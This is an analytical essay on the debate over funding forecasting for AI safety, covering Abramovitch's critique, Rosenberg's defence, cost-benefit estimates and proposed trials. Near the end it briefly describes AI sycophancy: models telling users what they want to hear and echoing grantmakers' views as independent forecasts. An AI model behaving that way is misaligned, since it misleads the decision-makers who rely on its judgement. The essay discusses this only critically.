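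Several people who make forecasts for a living agree with Abramovitch about this. The Swift Centre's representative thought forecasting had received too much money, nearly all of it misspent on platforms and research, and would give a site like Metaculus hundreds of thousands of dollars instead of millions. Another commenter had posted questions on Metaculus because they wanted to know the answers, but so few people responded that the results rarely changed the commenter's mind. An older essay, *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, raised the same concern about the AI tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus. Most of the longest-range questions about deep learning attracted few or no comments, and the skill involved seemed to be mostly extending a trend.

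Abramovitch goes further and thinks a funder could learn more by asking three smart people instead of a crowd. A researcher at the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of experimental results, replied that averaging many forecasts in her field cuts the squared error by about 60%. Statistical adjustments then cut the remaining error by about another 60%, leaving about 16% of the original.

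Her first figure partly supports Abramovitch. If even a very large crowd removes only 60% of the squared error, the correlation between people's errors is 0.4, so three people remove 40% of the squared error and five remove 48%. Three smart friends would therefore get two-thirds of the benefit of an unlimited crowd, provided they are as accurate as the crowd's members and their errors are no more correlated. The remaining improvement comes mostly from the adjustments, which depend on research into past forecasts, so this argument supports funding research more than funding large platforms.

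#### Whether habit explains the funding

Abramovitch offers little evidence that donors keep funding forecasting out of habit, beyond his knowledge of the community and the fact that forecasting is fun. In the 2024 discussion, a commenter had pointed out that interest in forecasting was about as strong in effective altruism before any game-like platforms existed. A habit can also be useful. Donors who support forecasting partly because they enjoy it have a reason to check its benefits more carefully, but they may still find some.

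### Rosenberg's reply

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the longest defence and began by disclosing his conflict of interest. Abramovitch answered that it is hard to persuade people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it, and advised Rosenberg to assume that he would overrate forecasting. That advice is sensible, but it applies less to Rosenberg's admissions because they go against his interest.

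Much of the influence Rosenberg describes is confidential. He says that the institute's work has informed AI companies' policies on when to add safeguards as their models become more capable, and that it has advised senior American national security officials. His public evidence is mostly citations, including some in the *International AI Safety Report*, the *AI Index*, the New York Times and The Economist. The clearest example of a public decision is Open Philanthropy's request for AI benchmarks.

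Rosenberg also argues that Abramovitch is wrong to compare forecasting with cage-free hens, malaria nets and AI legislation, where donors can count the results. He would compare it with think tanks and publishers of data such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are spread thinly over many users. He admits that most attempts to measure what those organisations achieve have disappointed him, and he would like his own institute to do better. The comparison explains why evidence of forecasting's benefits is scarce, but it doesn't show that the benefits exist. A sceptic could reply that donors may be overpaying for think tanks too.

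Rosenberg argues more convincingly that donors should pay for forecasting even though Polymarket and its rival Kalshi have raised billions of dollars from investors. He says prediction markets give traders little reason to work on distant or improbable events, or to explain their reasoning. They also have no good way to estimate what effects a policy would have, and in his experience such questions are often the most useful to decision-makers. Commercial markets will therefore tend to leave out many of the questions an AI safety funder cares about.

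Rosenberg concedes that the impact of forecasting research has been "far from the dream I've long had for it". He has been underwhelmed by how well typical experts and superforecasters predict AI progress. He also says forecasts work best alongside detailed research reports, which often don't exist. His surveys have included few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, so they haven't been a fair test of that group's predictions against everyone else's. He has "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether the work will have enough impact in future.

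A Founders Pledge employee, also a superforecaster, thought it was too early to judge because the institute had existed for only a little over three years. The employee thought forecasting had too much prestige in effective altruism, but wanted donors to consider more precise forecasting methods, new platforms, forecasting teams inside influential institutions, and forecasts for everyone to use separately. In the employee's view, greater precision was probably no longer worth funding, but a forecasting team inside a ministry could still be.

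#### Influence that might do harm

Even proof that forecasts had influenced decisions wouldn't show that they had done any good. One commenter recalled that the XPT superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of extinction from AI, and called that ludicrous. Their median was actually 0.38%. The commenter suspected that the institute's advice had made AI companies' safety policies worse. Rosenberg answered that its work with companies had mostly covered biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. That agreement removes the commenter's particular worry, but both groups could still be wrong. Another commenter raised a similar doubt about the Swift Centre's work for leading AI companies, tentatively arguing that working with most of them speeds up dangerous AI.

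A donor who is very worried about AI may therefore see a widely quoted low forecast as harmful, while a less worried donor sees it as a useful correction. They would disagree about whether to pay for another forecast even though they agree about how much influence the first one had.

### Competing with other AI safety grants

One commenter noticed that Rosenberg's reply consisted almost entirely of arguments about AI, and concluded that this kind of forecasting should perhaps count as a branch of AI safety. In that case, the commenter said, it has to be a better use of money than other AI safety projects, which is a much higher standard than being useful at all. Rosenberg largely accepted the comparison. He said most of the institute's money goes to AI questions or to automating forecasting, and proposed that funders treat measuring AI as a category alongside governance and technical research.

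Judging forecasting this way also weakens part of Abramovitch's case. A commenter who defended the grants pointed out that most of the money would otherwise have gone to other work on AI and the long-term future, not to helping hens or fighting malaria. Another noticed that Abramovitch's list of proven successes included no advances in technical AI safety. If grants had to visibly reduce harm within a few years, much of AI safety would fail the test along with forecasting.

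Since a forecast doesn't make any AI system safer by itself, its value to an AI safety funder lies in making other grants better. It pays for itself when

share of other grants it informs × improvement in those grants ≥ cost of forecasting ÷ cost of other grants.

According to a commenter, the Forecasting Fund gave $15.9 million in 2025. That is about 4.5% of the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year. If forecasts informed a tenth of that $351 million, those grants would have had to do 45% more good to justify the cost of forecasting. With $1 billion of AI safety grants, the required improvement is only 16%, which forecasts could achieve by moving about a sixth of the informed money to projects twice as good. Forecasting becomes easier to justify as AI safety budgets grow, because one forecast can guide more money. The calculation leaves out benefits to governments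 and other funders, which Rosenberg considers important, and it assumes that somebody acts on the forecasts.

Both Coefficient Giving and EA Funds now make forecasting compete with other AI work for grants. EA Funds lists forecasting and field-building among the areas that support the main aims of its new Transformative AI Fund. The fund started with about $1 million, a tenth of the Forecasting Research Institute's latest large grant, and its grants will usually be below $150,000. A grant of that size could pay for a pilot study or a small panel but not for a platform like Metaculus. The fund may suit critics such as a Swift Centre forecaster who thought Coefficient Giving had favoured big institutions over smaller and stranger projects. EA Funds also promises quarterly reports on what it funds and why, so outsiders may be able to see how forecasting proposals fare against others.

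A commenter on Abramovitch's essay thought closing the separate fund would make forecasting grants more useful, because staff would probably judge them by the same criteria as other grants. But a grantmaker who compares a forecasting project with a laboratory experiment may favour the experiment because its results are easier to see. Abramovitch was pleased that the fund had closed but still expected Coefficient Giving to spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027.

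### What would count as proof

The institute has shown its confidential case studies mainly to its funders and let them assess the studies' value. This is a reasonable way to protect clients' secrets, but it leaves other donors relying on the judgement of people who had already decided to fund the institute. Coefficient Giving's later behaviour is also inconclusive. It closed the fund, which suggests disappointment, but it kept making key grants, so it may still have seen some value.

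An independent reviewer could help settle the dispute. The Social Science Prediction Platform researcher suggested pooling confidential projects and roughly estimating their impact, and offered to describe cases privately to an outsider. She would ask what share of an organisation's budget is informed by forecasts, then how much the forecasts influence that spending. Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small chance by a huge sum, but he was willing to talk privately. If a known sceptic like him reviewed the cases and published only a verdict, it would be more convincing than another summary by a forecasting organisation.

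In 2024, commenters argued that if forecasts are useful, companies should pay for them. Others replied that an executive takes the blame when a forecast proves him wrong but gets only a small part of the gain when it helps the company. In the 2026 debate, the founder of two companies that have run forecasting systems for more than 150 organisations said that no client had ever cancelled because the forecasts were inaccurate. He said clients cancelled because too few employees took part, or because leaders ignored forecasts that were accurate but unwelcome. He sells such systems, so he has a reason to blame the customers. But his experience suggests that a company's willingness to pay for forecasts doesn't prove they improve its decisions, and that extra accuracy may achieve little if leaders don't intend to use it.

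He proposes that leaders agree in advance how a forecast will change what they do. For instance, a funder could commit to paying for a project if a panel puts the chance of some event above 30%, and to rejecting it otherwise. Outsiders could then tell whether the forecast decided the grant. The funder would lose some freedom to respond to things the forecasting question left out, so this would work best for decisions that depend mainly on one uncertain event.

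The best evidence would come from an experiment. The Social Science Prediction Platform researcher is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, and an AI safety funder could run one too. Staff would make a provisional decision on every proposal, receive a relevant forecast for a random half, and then decide again on all of them. If they reversed 5% of decisions without a forecast and 15% with one, about 140 proposals in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025 and presumably rejected many proposals, so it could probably finish the trial within a year or so.

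The trial would show whether forecasts change decisions, which nobody has publicly shown for AI safety grants. To find out whether the new decisions were better, the funder would have to follow the projects for several years and have someone who hadn't seen the forecasts rate the results. Even then, the raters would judge the research and policy work itself, because nobody can observe how much a single grant lowered the risk of catastrophe.

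### Whether cheap AI forecasters change the case

AI has become good at forecasting sooner than many people expected. In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving thought AI models might match superforecasters before 2030. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute was reporting that they had on its own test, although critics say part of the result may come from the models copying market prices.

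Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper. Open Philanthropy agreed to pay $231,000 for the review of Carlsmith's report. If a forecast at that price would improve a decision by $1 million when used, it is worth buying only if there is at least a 23% chance that the decision-maker will use it. At a hundredth of the price, a 0.23% chance is enough. A funder could then afford forecasts for hundreds of routine grants, and could give the AI confidential documents that it would never show to a crowd. AI could also search for questions whose answers would divide sceptics from worried experts, which takes so many conditional forecasts that human forecasters get bored.

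However, cheap forecasts may be a reason to give less. Coefficient Giving expected general AI models to improve at forecasting even without special training for it. AI companies are already paying for that improvement, so a grant aimed at accuracy might only bring it forward by a few months. Platforms that rely on human forecasters would also have more trouble justifying millions of dollars a year if a model can give a similar answer for a few dollars.

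The case for funding what companies are unlikely to supply is stronger. In its call, Coefficient Giving pointed out that a good track record is often not enough to convince a decision-maker, and asked for tools that explain forecasts or break a vague worry into questions people can check. It also wanted tests for sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. Companies have little reason to remove mild flattery, because users like it. But it would be a serious fault for a funder, because a model could repeat grantmakers' own opinions to them as an independent forecast.

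Price was also not the main reason clients ignored accurate forecasts. Eli Lifland doubted in 2024 that even excellent AI forecasters would persuade many people, since beliefs often follow status and social circles. The Social Science Prediction Platform researcher is more hopeful, because AI systems that do work themselves may use forecasts more readily than human managers do. If funders let AI do more of their grant assessment, forecasts could start to affect decisions without senior staff having to change their habits. The people in charge would still have to check that the forecasts deserve that influence.
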